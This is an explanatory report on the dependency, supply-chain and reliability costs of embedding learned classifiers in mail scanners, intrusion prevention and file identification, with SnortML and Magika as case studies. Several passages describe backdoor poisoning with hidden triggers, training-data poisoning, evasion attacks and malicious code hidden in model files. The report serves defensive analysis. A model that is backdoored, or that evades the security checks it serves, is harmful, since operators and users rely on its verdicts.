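# Dependency and supply-chain costs of embedding machine-learning models in security infrastructure

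## What a learned classifier adds to a security system

Mail scanners, intrusion prevention systems and bot filters examine traffic and decide what to let through. Early products followed handwritten rules. Many current ones also contain a learned classifier, a program that sorts inputs, such as files or web requests, by patterns learned from data. Vendors add these classifiers because they can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for yet.

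A classifier also adds files, libraries and update services that whoever runs the product has to trust. These become part of the product's supply chain, meaning everything made by others that it depends on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, divides the machine-learning supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An attacker can tamper with any of these, and any of them can break without an attack.

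### Signatures, models and error rates

A signature describes a known threat. The simplest kind is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which matches only exact copies of that file. Other signatures describe a sequence of bytes, sometimes with gaps, so they match a family of related files. An analyst writes each signature for a particular threat, and another analyst can usually read it and see why it matched a file.

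To build a learned classifier, developers collect many files labeled harmful or harmless. A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the classifier's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier gives each new file a score, and the product blocks the file if the score passes a threshold someone has chosen. Because no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "block this trojan", the classifier can flag a file that no analyst has ever seen, but its mistakes are hard to trace to a cause.

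Two rates describe how well either kind of detector works. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Making a classifier's threshold stricter tends to raise both. Suppose a company receives a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. A detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 9,900 of them, misses 100, and holds back 990 harmless messages. If only 1,000 messages are harmful, the same detector catches 990 and holds back 999 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms are false even though neither rate has changed.

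### One attachment, with rules and then with a model

ClamAV, an open-source scanner that Cisco maintains chiefly for mail gateways, is an example of scanning by signatures. When an email carries a zip archive with a Windows program inside, ClamAV separates the attachment from the message, identifies its file type and unpacks it. It can open about thirty kinds of archive and container, and it can unpack Windows programs that ten different tools have compressed or disguised. The scanner then compares the contents with its signature databases, and the gateway delivers or quarantines the message according to the result. An updater fetches new databases and checks their digital signatures, so that the scanner runs only definitions from a trusted publisher. Users can report a harmless file that the scanner has flagged, but a correction usually takes at least 48 hours to appear in the official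 databases.

Even here the administrator trusts the parsers (the code that reads each file format), the matching engine, the signatures and the updater. All of them belong to the trusted computing base. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. In practice, a component belongs to the base if its failure can break the system's security.

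With a learned classifier, the scanner still receives and unpacks the attachment, but the system also depends on data collected earlier to train the model. The mail filter Rspamd, for example, has an optional neural network that learns from the mail it processes. The network sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail according to the action the filter took on each, and trains once it has collected a set number of samples. It keeps the two groups equal in size, so spammers in effect write half of the training data.

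Training produces weights that the system must store, often in a file. Rspamd keeps its neural networks in Redis, a database, so that filters on several machines can share them. Anyone who can write to that database can change the verdicts of every filter that reads from it.

The scanner needs a loader to read the stored weights and rebuild the model as objects in memory. This step is called deserialization, and some formats, including Python's built-in pickle, can run code in the process.

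The classifier works on numbers, so other code must convert the attachment into numerical features, such as its size or how often certain words occur. Producing these features usually requires separate reference data. For example, according to Debian's manual page, the neural-network plugin for SpamAssassin, another mail filter, depends on a vocabulary and by default makes no prediction unless a message contains at least ten entries from it. A damaged or outdated vocabulary could therefore leave mail unscored even if the model's weights are intact.

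The runtime, such as TensorFlow or ONNX Runtime, then computes the score. If it uses an accelerator chip, the chip's drivers and firmware also become part of the trusted computing base. The loader, runtime and feature code all depend on other packages. Even the simple SpamAssassin plugin needs a database, a matching driver module and, for most database types, a username and password.

Finally, the vendor or operator needs an update channel for new weights and new feature data. In Rspamd's sample configuration, a network can be retrained up to twenty more times. Redis keeps it for two days, so the network that scored last week's mail may no longer exist when somebody asks about a verdict.

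Most of the additions have a relative in the older design:

| Added with the model | Nearest counterpart in a rules-only scanner |
|---|---|
| Training data | Malware samples that analysts study |
| Weights file | Signature database |
| Loader | Code that reads the signature database |
| Runtime | Matching engine |
| Feature data | Tables for recognizing file types |
| Packages | Bundled libraries, such as archive unpackers |
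| Update channel | Signature updater |

A scanner that gains a model normally keeps everything in the right-hand column, so it has the items in both columns. New weights can change the verdict on any file, whereas a new signature affects only the files that match it.

### Four kinds of harm

The most serious failure is code execution, where a model file or a package runs an attacker's instructions. It is usually called remote code execution when the attacker can do this from another machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes how malicious code can enter a model package when someone saves it, or sit in an installation script, and run when a user loads the contents. The model may still perform as expected, in which case accuracy tests won't reveal the attack. In a 2024 case cited in the centre's guidance, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it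 unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware as well.

A learned classifier can make harmful mistakes even when no one is attacking it. For fifty hours from April 22, 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, marked genuine Adobe emails as spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that Microsoft attributed the error to the emails' similarity to ones used in spam attacks. ANY.RUN, a malware analysis service, also found that Microsoft's Defender product had wrongly flagged Adobe document links as malicious, and that users had uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files to ANY.RUN, with sensitive data from hundreds of companies. The service made those analyses private to stop the leak. On April 25, a day after the Adobe problem ended, Exchange Online began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam.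 BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed this by reverting to the previous version of the model.

Attackers can also cause wrong verdicts, either by crafting an input that the classifier will pass (an evasion attack) or by tampering with the examples it learns from (data poisoning).

An outage is a different sort of failure because the classifier gives no verdict. The weights may fail to load, the feature data may exceed the program's size limit, or the runtime may crash and crash the surrounding process too. Designers have to decide in advance what happens to traffic during an outage. The system can fail open, which lets traffic through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it. A mail gateway that fails open lets malware in, while one that fails closed delays mail.

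That leaves behavior nobody can inspect. The Australian guidance describes backdoor poisoning, in which someone alters a model so that it misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger but otherwise performs normally, and warns that such changes are hard to detect before testing. Testing helps only if the tests include the trigger. Unintentional errors are also hard to explain. Microsoft could say that Adobe's mail resembled spam, but that described the error more than it explained it, and in the Gmail case Microsoft replaced the whole model. Some tools show which features weigh most in a model's outputs, though the guidance describes the field as still evolving. Until these tools improve, a buyer has few ways to rule out a fault that has not yet appeared.

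### Why faults cost more in a security product

The same defects would matter less in a program that sorts holiday photographs. A security scanner opens files that a careful person would delete, so an attacker can reach it just by sending a message, without a password or existing access to the system. Such products also often run with high privileges.

A recent flaw shows how these two properties combine. On October 14, Cisco (2026) disclosed that an email with a crafted attachment could let an outsider write files on its Secure Email Gateway and run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. The gateway mishandled attachments when its file reputation service, part of the malware protection, was on, so turning on a protective feature exposed the device. Cisco had updates ready but no workaround, and it warned that attackers with root access might erase the evidence. eSecurity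 Planet's *Cisco Email Gateway Zero-Day Under Attack, Root Access at Risk* (2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-76519 in CVE, the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. It scores 9.8 on the CVSS severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10, because the attack works over the network, is not complex, requires no account or user action, and seriously damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20337* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 7.5 for a ClamAV flaw that lets a crafted zip file stop the scanner. That attack is just as open to outsiders, but its listed effect is a loss of service.

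Cisco's October advisory was the second such alarm for its gateways in a month. *Cisco warns customers of actively exploited zero-day in email gateways* (Kapko, 2026) reported in September on a flaw that attackers used before Cisco disclosed and patched it. *Critical Cisco Secure Email Gateway zero-day gives attackers root access* (Constantin, 2026) quoted a description of remote code execution at root level as "about as good a foothold as an attacker gets". The October advisory does not attribute the flaw to a learned model, but the case is relevant because a model loader or runtime inside a gateway would sit in the same position and would often inherit the same privileges.

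A classifier's errors also affect more people when it handles shared traffic, even if no intruder is involved. All of an organization's mail may pass through one gateway, and a cloud provider may run one model for many organizations. A false-positive rate that would be a nuisance on a single laptop then interrupts business for thousands of people.

### What rules-only scanners already carry

The older design has security flaws too. On July 1, ClamAV (2026) published fixes for seven numbered vulnerabilities, all in code that parses or unpacks files. One, in an unpacker for disguised Windows programs, had been there since 2004. Five weeks later, ClamAV (2026) fixed eight more, including the zip flaw that INCIBE scored at 7.5. The scanner also has a supply chain. One of the August fixes came from UnRAR, an outside project whose library ClamAV bundles, and both releases updated third-party packages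 because of security advisories.

Some signatures contain executable code. ClamAV's *Bytecode Signatures* describes small programs that the scanner runs against a file to check whether it is malicious. An update to the rules can therefore deliver code, which is why ClamAV's digital signatures on its databases matter.

Rules also give wrong verdicts, sometimes for longer. *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (Okemwa, 2026) traces a later incident in the same mail service to an updated rule for detecting suspicious web addresses. According to Microsoft's notice, *EX1227432* (2026), the incident lasted from February 5 to February 12, 2026, more than three times as long as the Adobe episode. Single incidents are little evidence of how often either method fails, but these do show that machine learning isn't the cause of every false alarm, crash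 or intrusion in a security product.

A fair comparison is between the same scanner with and without the model, and the difference depends on how the vendor builds the model. A classifier that reads raw bytes may need a runtime and a weights file but no new parser. One that takes its features from an unpacked Windows program relies on unpacking code like ClamAV's, in which outside researchers have found mistakes more than twenty years old. Any fault in that code now affects the model's verdict as well as that of the scanner's rules.

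## SnortML and the software that runs models

SnortML is a machine-learning classifier that Cisco added in March 2024 to Snort 3, an open-source intrusion prevention system that Cisco also builds into its Secure Firewall products. SnortML reads raw bytes from web requests that Snort has already parsed, so it needs no parser of its own. It does need a runtime, the software that runs the model, and researchers have found serious flaws in several widely used runtimes.

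### What signatures miss

Snort's signatures, called rules, typically block requests that contain the trigger for a known vulnerability. Stultz (2024), in *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine*, explained that a rule can search only the vulnerable parameter of a request, so a well-written rule causes few or no false positives.

According to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* (2024), analysts fit signatures tightly to a known attack because a looser signature would also match legitimate traffic. A modest variation on the attack can then get through. Protection against a new attack is also delayed while someone captures it and writes, tests and ships a rule, which takes days or weeks according to Stack Overflow's *When the Sensor Starts Thinking*.

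SQL injection shows why a classifier might help. Many websites build database commands out of text that visitors type, and an attacker can type text that changes the command. The same technique works against thousands of applications and can be written in countless ways, so a rule for one shop's search box may do nothing for another site's login form. A classifier trained on many examples can learn what the attempts have in common. Cisco calls the classifier's targets "zero-day variants", meaning new exploits of a known type. The model is unlikely to recognize a type of attack that its training data did not include.

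### From web request to verdict

When a visitor searches an online shop for red shoes, the browser puts the search words in the query string, the part of the web address after the question mark. Snort's HTTP inspector parses the request and makes its parts available to other components. SnortML takes the query string and, if an administrator has turned this on, the request body, which usually holds the contents of web forms.

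The classifier then scores those bytes. In the example network that Stultz published, Snort first pads the input with zeros to a fixed length. An embedding layer replaces each byte with a short list of numbers learned in training. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) then processes the sequence in order, keeping a summary of the earlier bytes, so the same character can count differently depending on what came before it. A final layer reduces the result to one number, the estimated probability that the request contains an exploit. If that number is high enough, Snort raises an alert, and administrators can choose to block the request as well.

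SnortML runs alongside Snort's ordinary rules, and either can raise an alert alone. If the model misses an attack, a rule may still catch it. But a harmless request has to get past both detectors, so adding the model can only increase the number of false positives.

The model also scores each request separately. An attacker may send one request to see how a site handles odd input, another to find a weak parameter and a third to exploit it. Stack Overflow points out that each request might score below the threshold even though an analyst would find the sequence suspicious.

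The firewall computes every score itself, which shortens the list of dependencies. Cisco therefore receives no customer traffic for scoring, and a failed connection to an outside service can't stop the detector.

### Which attacks it covers now

At launch the model detected only SQL injection. Cisco's *Snort 3 Inspector Reference* also lists command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run operating-system commands, from version 10.0 of the firewall software. In a later blog post, Cisco announced detection of cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a script that runs in another visitor's browser. The post shows SnortML blocking an attack on a court-records system. Cisco had no signature "created/enabled" for the attack, so one may have existed but been switched off. Neither the reference nor Cisco's current guide, *SnortML*, lists cross-site scripting, so a buyer who needs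 to detect it should ask which release and model can.

The version matters for the other classes too. The same guide recommends release 7.6.6 although 10.1 is available. Customers who follow that recommendation get a release that predates the command injection class.

Default settings narrow the coverage further. Cisco enables the detector by default only under its "Maximum Detection" policy, because it may affect performance. The Cisco reference lists the default scanning depth for request bodies as zero bytes, so the model scans only the query string until someone changes the setting. But Cisco's blog post bases its claims about cross-site scripting on scanning both query strings and request bodies. Version 10.1 widened the HTTP content that SnortML inspects, and Cisco now tells administrators to check the depth in force, since it can vary with software and rule updates.

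The model cannot read encrypted requests unless the firewall decrypts them first, which most organizations would have to arrange for most of their web traffic. The largest model reads 1,024 bytes, and Stack Overflow reports that SnortML truncates longer inputs before scoring them. Attacks over other protocols, such as those on file-sharing services, never reach the model.

### Cisco's test results

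Cisco's developers ran four sets of queries through SnortML. Three came from ordinary websites: the 1,000 most visited sites in Alexa's traffic ranking, the 5,000 most visited, and Common Crawl, a public web archive. The fourth came from BreakingPoint, a commercial tool that generates attack traffic. The counts below are Cisco's, and the false-positive rates are calculated from them.

| Test set | Queries | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False positives | False-positive rate |
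|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa 1000 | 14,148 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 1 in 272 |
| Alexa 5000 | 279,271 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 1 in 7,979 |
| Common Crawl | 9,836,863 | 220 | 0 | 243 | 1 in 40,480 |
| BreakingPoint | 540 | 539 | 1 | 0 | none in the test |

Cisco reports accuracy of at least 99.6% on every set. That figure means little on ordinary traffic, because a program that never raised an alert would have scored 100% on both Alexa sets and more than 99.99% on Common Crawl.

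The false-positive rates are more useful, and they vary by a factor of about 150. At a site that receives ten million harmless queries a day, the Common Crawl rate would produce about 250 false alarms and the Alexa 1000 rate about 37,000. Oddly, the larger Alexa list, which ought to include the top thousand sites, gave fewer false positives than the Alexa 1000. The developers must have used different queries for the sites that both lists share, or changed the model between runs. Either way, an operator can't tell from these numbers what rate to expect on its own applications.

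Even the best of these rates wastes a lot of analysts' time. SnortML raised 463 alerts on Common Crawl, and 243 of them were false, again because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic.

The zero in the "missed" column for Common Crawl is also weak evidence that SnortML missed no attacks there, because the white paper doesn't explain how the developers labeled nearly ten million queries. If they checked only the queries that SnortML flagged, they would have counted any attack it missed as a harmless query that it correctly ignored.

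The BreakingPoint result, a detection rate of 99.8%, has a more basic limitation, which is that Snort already had a handwritten signature for every attack in the test, as Cisco notes. SnortML therefore did nearly as well as the signatures on attacks they were built to detect. SnortML is meant to catch attacks that have no signature, and testing that ability would require attacks discovered after the developers had finished training the model.

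Some evidence comes from live traffic. Cisco staff enabled SnortML on the network of the Black Hat Asia 2025 security conference, where it flagged several attempts to run commands on remote servers. The attempts came from a class on attacking cloud software, so the team ignored them. The engineer who investigated wrote in a post that the team would never have seen them without SnortML. The anecdote is encouraging, but attacks are easy to find at a conference where many people practice them, and the post doesn't include a count of false alarms.

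Cisco measured 350 microseconds per verdict on an AMD processor running at 4.7 gigahertz. At that rate, one processor core doing nothing else could score about 2,850 queries a second. Cisco expects its firewalls to be faster, but the paper gives no measurements from one, and none under load. According to one estimate on Stack Overflow, a busy Snort installation has between a few hundred microseconds and a few milliseconds to spend on each packet, so SnortML could use a large part of that time. Cisco has since introduced smaller models for short queries, of 256 and 512 bytes, and says they are faster and no less effective. It has also announced a cache that would let the firewall reuse a recent verdict when the same input comes back.

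### What Cisco has not published

The largest gap concerns deliberate evasion. An attacker who knows that a firewall runs SnortML can rewrite an attack until it scores below the threshold. In May 2026 Stack Overflow reported that no public evaluation measured how often this works or which disguises succeed, although the detector was already in commercial firewalls. Signatures can also be evaded, often more easily, since anyone can read an open rule and write an attack that avoids it. But without figures, nobody can say how much harder SnortML makes it for attackers to avoid detection.

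A SnortML alert includes the request that caused it but doesn't mark which bytes raised the score. Techniques exist for tracing a score back to particular bytes, and according to Stack Overflow's article, they would suit this kind of network, but SnortML does not yet include one.

If an ordinary rule blocks legitimate traffic, an administrator can turn off that rule and keep thousands of others, but Cisco's reference lists only one rule for SnortML. For a false positive, Cisco advises switching SnortML to alerting, which stops it from blocking, and sending in a report. A false positive on one web form can therefore leave an operator without any SnortML blocking on the traffic that the policy covers until Cisco supplies a better model. Stack Overflow's article recommends starting the detector in alerting mode and watching it for at least two weeks before letting it block anything.

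### What the detector brings with it

Snort loads its models through LibML, a library that Cisco wrote for this purpose. According to Snort's project page, C++ programs can use LibML to load, configure and run machine-learning models. The release notes in NewReleases' *Snort v3.9.6.0* list LibML 2.0.0 as a dependency.

LibML in turn uses TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, as its runtime. It also includes XNNPACK, a Google library of fast mathematical routines for neural networks. Android describes XNNPACK as a source of low-level building blocks for frameworks, not something for practitioners to use directly. XNNPACK processes data from unknown senders, though few firewall administrators will have heard of it.

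Talos, Cisco's threat research group, trains SnortML's models and distributes them in Lightweight Security Packages, the same updates that deliver Snort's rules. Operators therefore don't have to trust another update service, but a bad update can now do more kinds of damage because it may change a model as well as a rule. SnortML adds no vocabulary or other feature data because its neural network reads bytes directly.

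That leaves five of the seven items in the general list of additions, which is fairly few for a neural network: training data, weights, a loader, a runtime and packages. Stack Overflow's article proposes feeding confirmed attacks from customers' networks back into training, which could improve detection but would also give attackers a way to influence the training data.

### The limits on models

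According to Stultz, SnortML accepts only models with one input tensor and one output tensor. Tensors are the arrays of numbers that machine-learning software uses to handle data. Both tensors must contain 32-bit floating-point numbers, an ordinary format for decimals, and the output must be a single value.

These limits keep the interface between Snort and the model simple. Snort always passes the model one array and compares the one number it returns with a threshold. Snort never has to interpret text, a list of unknown length or some other complicated result, so there is less code that could contain mistakes. The limits also stop an administrator from accidentally loading a model built for another job, such as one that sorts requests into ten categories.

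The rules offer little protection against a hostile file. They cover the neural network's input and output but don't restrict the operations in between. The software also can't count a model's tensors until it has read the file, so a hostile file could exploit a flaw in the code that reads it before the check runs.

The limits also have no bearing on the model's quality. The network in Stultz's tutorial is trained on just two samples and meets all of them. A model that returned zero for every request would also meet them, as would one with a backdoor that made it return zero only when it saw a secret phrase. Operators have to rely on Talos to train the models properly and on the update system to deliver the right ones.

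### Known flaws in runtimes

Most runtimes are written largely in C++, which leaves programmers to keep the code within the memory set aside for each piece of data. If they make a mistake, the program may read or overwrite adjacent memory. Reading it can reveal secrets. Overwriting it usually crashes the program, but a skilled attacker can sometimes choose what gets written so that the program runs their instructions.

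Of the four projects in the table, SnortML uses only TensorFlow. The flaws in llama.cpp, ONNX and Triton are evidence about runtimes in general, not about Snort. A TensorFlow flaw would matter to SnortML only if Snort's copy contained the faulty code and an attacker could reach it.

| Flaw | Software | What the attacker needs | Affected versions | CVSS 3 score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-23561 | TensorFlow Lite | A hostile model file | Before 2.5.3, 2.6.3 and 2.7.1 in their series | 8.8 | Those versions and 2.8.0 |
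| CVE-2024-27318 | onnx package | A hostile model file | Up to 1.15.0 | 7.5 | 1.16.0 |
| CVE-2026-43630 | llama.cpp | A hostile saved-state file | b5702 to b7653 | 6.5 | Later builds |
| CVE-2023-25668 | TensorFlow | Control of an operation's inputs | Before 2.11.1 | 9.8 | 2.11.1 and 2.12.0 |
| CVE-2026-21869 | llama.cpp's web server | A hostile request | Up to commit 55d4206c8 | 8.8 | None at publication |
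| CVE-2025-23319 | NVIDIA Triton | Network access to the server | Before 25.07 | 8.1 | 25.07 |
| CVE-2026-137567 | llama.cpp's RPC server | An open network port | b11450 to b12657 | 9.8 | b12658 |

A 2022 flaw in TensorFlow Lite, the edition of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, let a crafted model write past the end of an array. The maintainers warned that under some conditions an attacker could use this to change memory anywhere in the program. A 2024 flaw in the onnx package, which is separate from ONNX Runtime but reads the same model format, let a hostile model access other files on the machine. A model may keep its weights in a second file, and the package failed to ensure that this file was in the model's own folder. The maintainers had tried to fix this problem in version 1.13.0, but the 2024 flaw bypassed that fix.

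llama.cpp is a popular open-source program for running large language models on one's own computers. It can save the state of a session and restore it later. In versions with the flaw described by INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026), a crafted state file could make the program write memory addresses into its logs, which would help with a further attack. The attacker first needs permission to write to the folder where the program keeps those files. Someone with that much access can usually do other harm anyway, which helps explain the medium severity.

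For a firewall that loads only its vendor's models, such flaws matter mainly if an attacker gets into the vendor's build system or update channel. They matter much more to people who download models from strangers. Other frameworks, including PyTorch, have also had serious loading flaws.

Flaws that hostile input can trigger deserve the most attention in a security product, because its job is to examine whatever arrives. TensorFlow's 2023 flaw let an operation that rounds numbers to a lower precision read memory outside the intended area, and the maintainers warned of crashes or remote code execution. Its severity score of 9.8 is based on the assumption that an outsider can choose the operation's inputs, including its settings. That may be impossible in a detector whose model fixes the settings and takes only a padded string from the network, so an operator can't judge how urgent the update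 is from the score alone.

OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which llama.cpp's web server accepted a negative number for one request setting without checking it and could then write outside the proper memory area. An attacker could trigger this just by sending the server a request, without a special file. NVD's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates the disclosure to January 7, 2026.

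Triton is NVIDIA's software for serving models over a network. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, described how an attacker with no account could take control of a server by combining three flaws in the component that runs models written in Python. One flaw made an error message reveal the name of a private area of memory, and Triton did not stop outsiders from asking to use that area. The other two let requests read and write memory outside the permitted bounds. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, and neither company had reported any attacks when Wiz published the details.

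The llama.cpp flaw of November 2026 was in the optional RPC server, which spreads a model's work over several machines. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the server skipped a safety check when asked to copy data into an empty tensor and had no built-in way to verify who was connecting. Anyone who could reach its port could crash it or possibly run code. As of November 27, nobody had reported an attack or published a working exploit. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists a severity of 9.3 on version 4 of the CVSS scale, which counts as critical.

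People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and never start the RPC server were not exposed. The project's documentation already called the component "fragile and insecure" and told users to keep it off open networks. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in the same component with a similar cause, in which the program skipped its checks when one field contained a zero. The maintainers fixed that flaw in build b8492. The November flaw first appears in b11450, so it entered the code after the earlier fix.

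llama.cpp features heavily here partly because researchers have been looking at it closely. In August, Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported on ten more memory-safety flaws presented at that security conference. A runtime with a shorter list may be safer, or may have had less scrutiny.

### Isolating the runtime

The simplest defense is to leave out code that the model does not need. TensorFlow supports well over a thousand operations, but a small network like the one in Stultz's tutorial needs only a handful. If a build contains just those operations, a flaw in any of the others does not affect it. The same applies to optional services. Flaws in llama.cpp's RPC server, for example, did not affect users who ran without one. However, a future model may need an operation that the developers removed, and the vendor would then have to update the runtime together with the weights.

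A stronger measure is to run the model in a separate process, with no network access, no permission to read other files and as few privileges as possible. This also keeps a crash in the model's process from stopping the detection engine. In October 2026, Cisco (2026) disclosed a flaw in Snort 3's code for unpacking Visual Basic macros, the small programs inside Office documents. Crafted data could make the whole detection engine restart. The flaw was in a conventional parser, not in SnortML, but a memory error in any library that shares the engine's process could have the same effect.

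SnortML's narrow interface would suit this arrangement well, because the main program would only have to send up to 1,024 bytes to the separate process and get one number back. On ordinary hardware, passing messages between processes usually takes much less time than the 350 microseconds Cisco measured for the verdict itself. If the model's process crashed, the rules would keep working while it restarted. The designers would have to choose whether to let requests through during the restart with only the rules checking them (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

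An attacker who takes over the model's isolated process can't easily reach the rest of the firewall, but can still make the process return a low score for every request. The main program therefore should not let a low score from the model cancel an alert from a rule. SnortML already meets this condition because its rules and its model raise alerts independently.

Developers can also write the runtime in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, which prevents most out-of-bounds reads and writes or turns them into a controlled stop. This helps only with the parts they rewrite. A Rust program that calls TensorFlow still runs TensorFlow's C++ code. Rust also would not have stopped onnx from opening a file in the wrong folder.

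Patching can be slow when a library is several layers down. If Google fixed a flaw in XNNPACK, Cisco would have to bring the new version into LibML, build and test Snort with it, and release new firewall software for customers to install. Routine rule updates can deliver new models but generally not a new runtime. Until the new software is released, an administrator who knows about the flaw can do little except turn the detector off.

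Vendors also have more vulnerability reports to handle. Cisco Talos' *End-of-Life Announcement for Open-Source Snort2 and Strategic Security Updates for Snort3* (2026) describes months of work on Snort 3's security, including fixes for flaws that people found with help from large language models. Talos paused releases during this work, then released the improvements together in version 3.12.4.0. The llama.cpp project releases builds far more often. It published its fix for the RPC server on November 24, two days before the flaw became public, so anyone who installed new builds promptly had the fix before most attackers could have known about the flaw.

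## Magika in Gmail: better file identification and a new way to fail

Magika is a small neural network, developed at Google, that identifies a file's type, such as PDF, spreadsheet or script, from its contents. Gmail uses the result to choose which malware scanner examines an attachment. Unlike SnortML, which detects harmful web requests, Magika doesn't check whether a file is harmful. But if it misidentifies an attachment, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that can't recognize the malware in it.

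### Why the file type comes first

Malware takes a different form in each kind of file, so scanners are specialized. In a Word document the harmful instructions are often in a macro, while a Windows program consists entirely of instructions. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a scanner for Office documents with a separate analyzer for each file type. Each analyzer parses the document, extracts its macros, undoes attempts to disguise them and looks for common attack patterns. Google credited this scanner with a 10% rise in daily detection of Office documents containing malicious scripts, but it can only check documents that are sent to it.

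Gmail was already processing more than 300 billion attachments a week in 2020, and the most thorough scanners are too slow and expensive to run on all of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper arrangement, in which a fast check first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds nothing, a router identifies the file's type and passes the file to one or more specialized scanners.

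The router can't rely on the file's name, because the sender chose it. Many formats begin with a fixed sequence of "magic bytes", but attackers can fake or disguise those too. Many mail providers have a second reason to check the contents, because they ban certain types of attachment, such as Windows programs, whatever the sender calls them.

When the router misidentifies a file's type, the wrong scanner can finish normally, find nothing it recognizes and report no threat. The effect is similar to failing open, except that no component reports an error, so an operator has no obvious sign that anything went wrong.

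### How Magika works

Google released Magika as open-source software in February 2024. According to its research paper, *Magika* (2024), the first version could identify 113 file types, and its weights took up about 1 MB.

Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, so large files take about as long as small ones. The network turns those 1,536 bytes into a probability for each file type. Each type has its own threshold, and if no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic answer such as "text" or "unknown".

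The developers trained the network on 24 million files from GitHub, where programmers share code, and VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. Anyone can upload files to both sites, so strangers supplied much of the training data. The developers checked each file's size, its magic bytes or text encoding, and whether any antivirus engine had flagged it. Those checks would catch many mislabeled files, but probably not careful data poisoning.

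The first version of Magika took 5.77 milliseconds per file on a single processor core when it handled many files together. The developers built and trained the network with TensorFlow but chose to run it with ONNX Runtime, because that loaded the model about 15 times faster.

Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a version released that November that recognizes more than 200 file types. Some are so rare that the team couldn't find enough examples, so it had Gemini, Google's large language model, translate existing files into other formats. The team also rewrote Magika's core in Rust. The new version processes nearly 1,000 files per second on a recent MacBook Pro. It still relies on ONNX Runtime, and the rewrite didn't change that library's C++ code.

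Magika is less useful when a product has only part of a file. *MimeLens* (2026), a study of how to identify file fragments, points out that Magika expects the whole file. Given a single network packet, Magika takes its three samples from that packet, which may contain neither the beginning nor the end of the file. A mail gateway has the complete attachment, but an intrusion prevention system often has only pieces.

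### Accuracy compared with older tools

File identification tools usually test a file against handwritten rules. The best known, the Unix program `file`, is more than fifty years old. The Magika paper compared its neural network with `file`, two other rule-based tools (exiftool and trid) and guesslang, an earlier neural network that recognizes programming languages. The test set contained 1.2 million files, with about 10,000 for most file types.

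The paper scores each tool with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a tool labels 100 files as PDFs and 90 of them really are PDFs. Its precision for that type is 90%. If the collection contained 150 PDFs in total, the tool found 90 of 150, so its recall is 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 72%, below the ordinary average of 75%, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower number. The overall scores in the table are averages of F1 over the types each tool supports.

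| Type of file | `file` | Best of the four other tools | Magika |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supported types | 84% | 88% | 99% |
| Windows programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Excel workbooks (.xlsx) | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Java archives | 64% | 74% | 98% |
| JavaScript | 81% | 88% | 99% |
| HTML | 58% | 81% | 94% |
| PowerShell scripts | 1% | 91% | 99% |
| Visual Basic code | not supported | 51% | 99% |
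| Plain text | 17% | 17% | 84% |

Among the older tools, `file` scored highest overall, at 88%, in a mode that gives standardized type names. The Magika paper reports a 12-percentage-point advantage for Magika over that mode.

Magika's advantage over older tools is mostly in text formats. The older tools were already nearly perfect on Windows programs and modern Excel workbooks, which have a rigid structure. PowerShell scripts and JavaScript files are both text with no required opening bytes, so it is hard to write a rule that tells them apart. This matters for security because attackers often send scripts.

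How much a mail service gains from Magika depends on which file types its users receive. The test set gives rare and common types equal weight, but they are not equally common in real mail. In *Testing Magika*, Cannings (2024) tried an early version on 124,791 attachments collected from spam. About 98% were PDFs, which both Magika and `file` recognized, so the two tools could differ on only about 2,000 files.

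Some of those differences were important. Magika found 65 Rich Text Format (RTF) documents, while `file` found 40. At least one of the additional documents had a malformed header that Microsoft's software accepts and `file` does not, a quirk that attackers know about. But Magika mislabeled two archives in ACE, an old compressed format, one as a Flash animation and the other as a disk image. It also took 22 minutes to process the collection, about 17 times as long as `file`, though this was the slower Python version.

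The 99% score is also weak evidence of Magika's accuracy on malicious files, which a malware scanner most needs to identify. To keep the labels reliable, the developers sensibly removed every VirusTotal file that any antivirus engine had flagged as malicious, since malware is more likely to have a disguised type.

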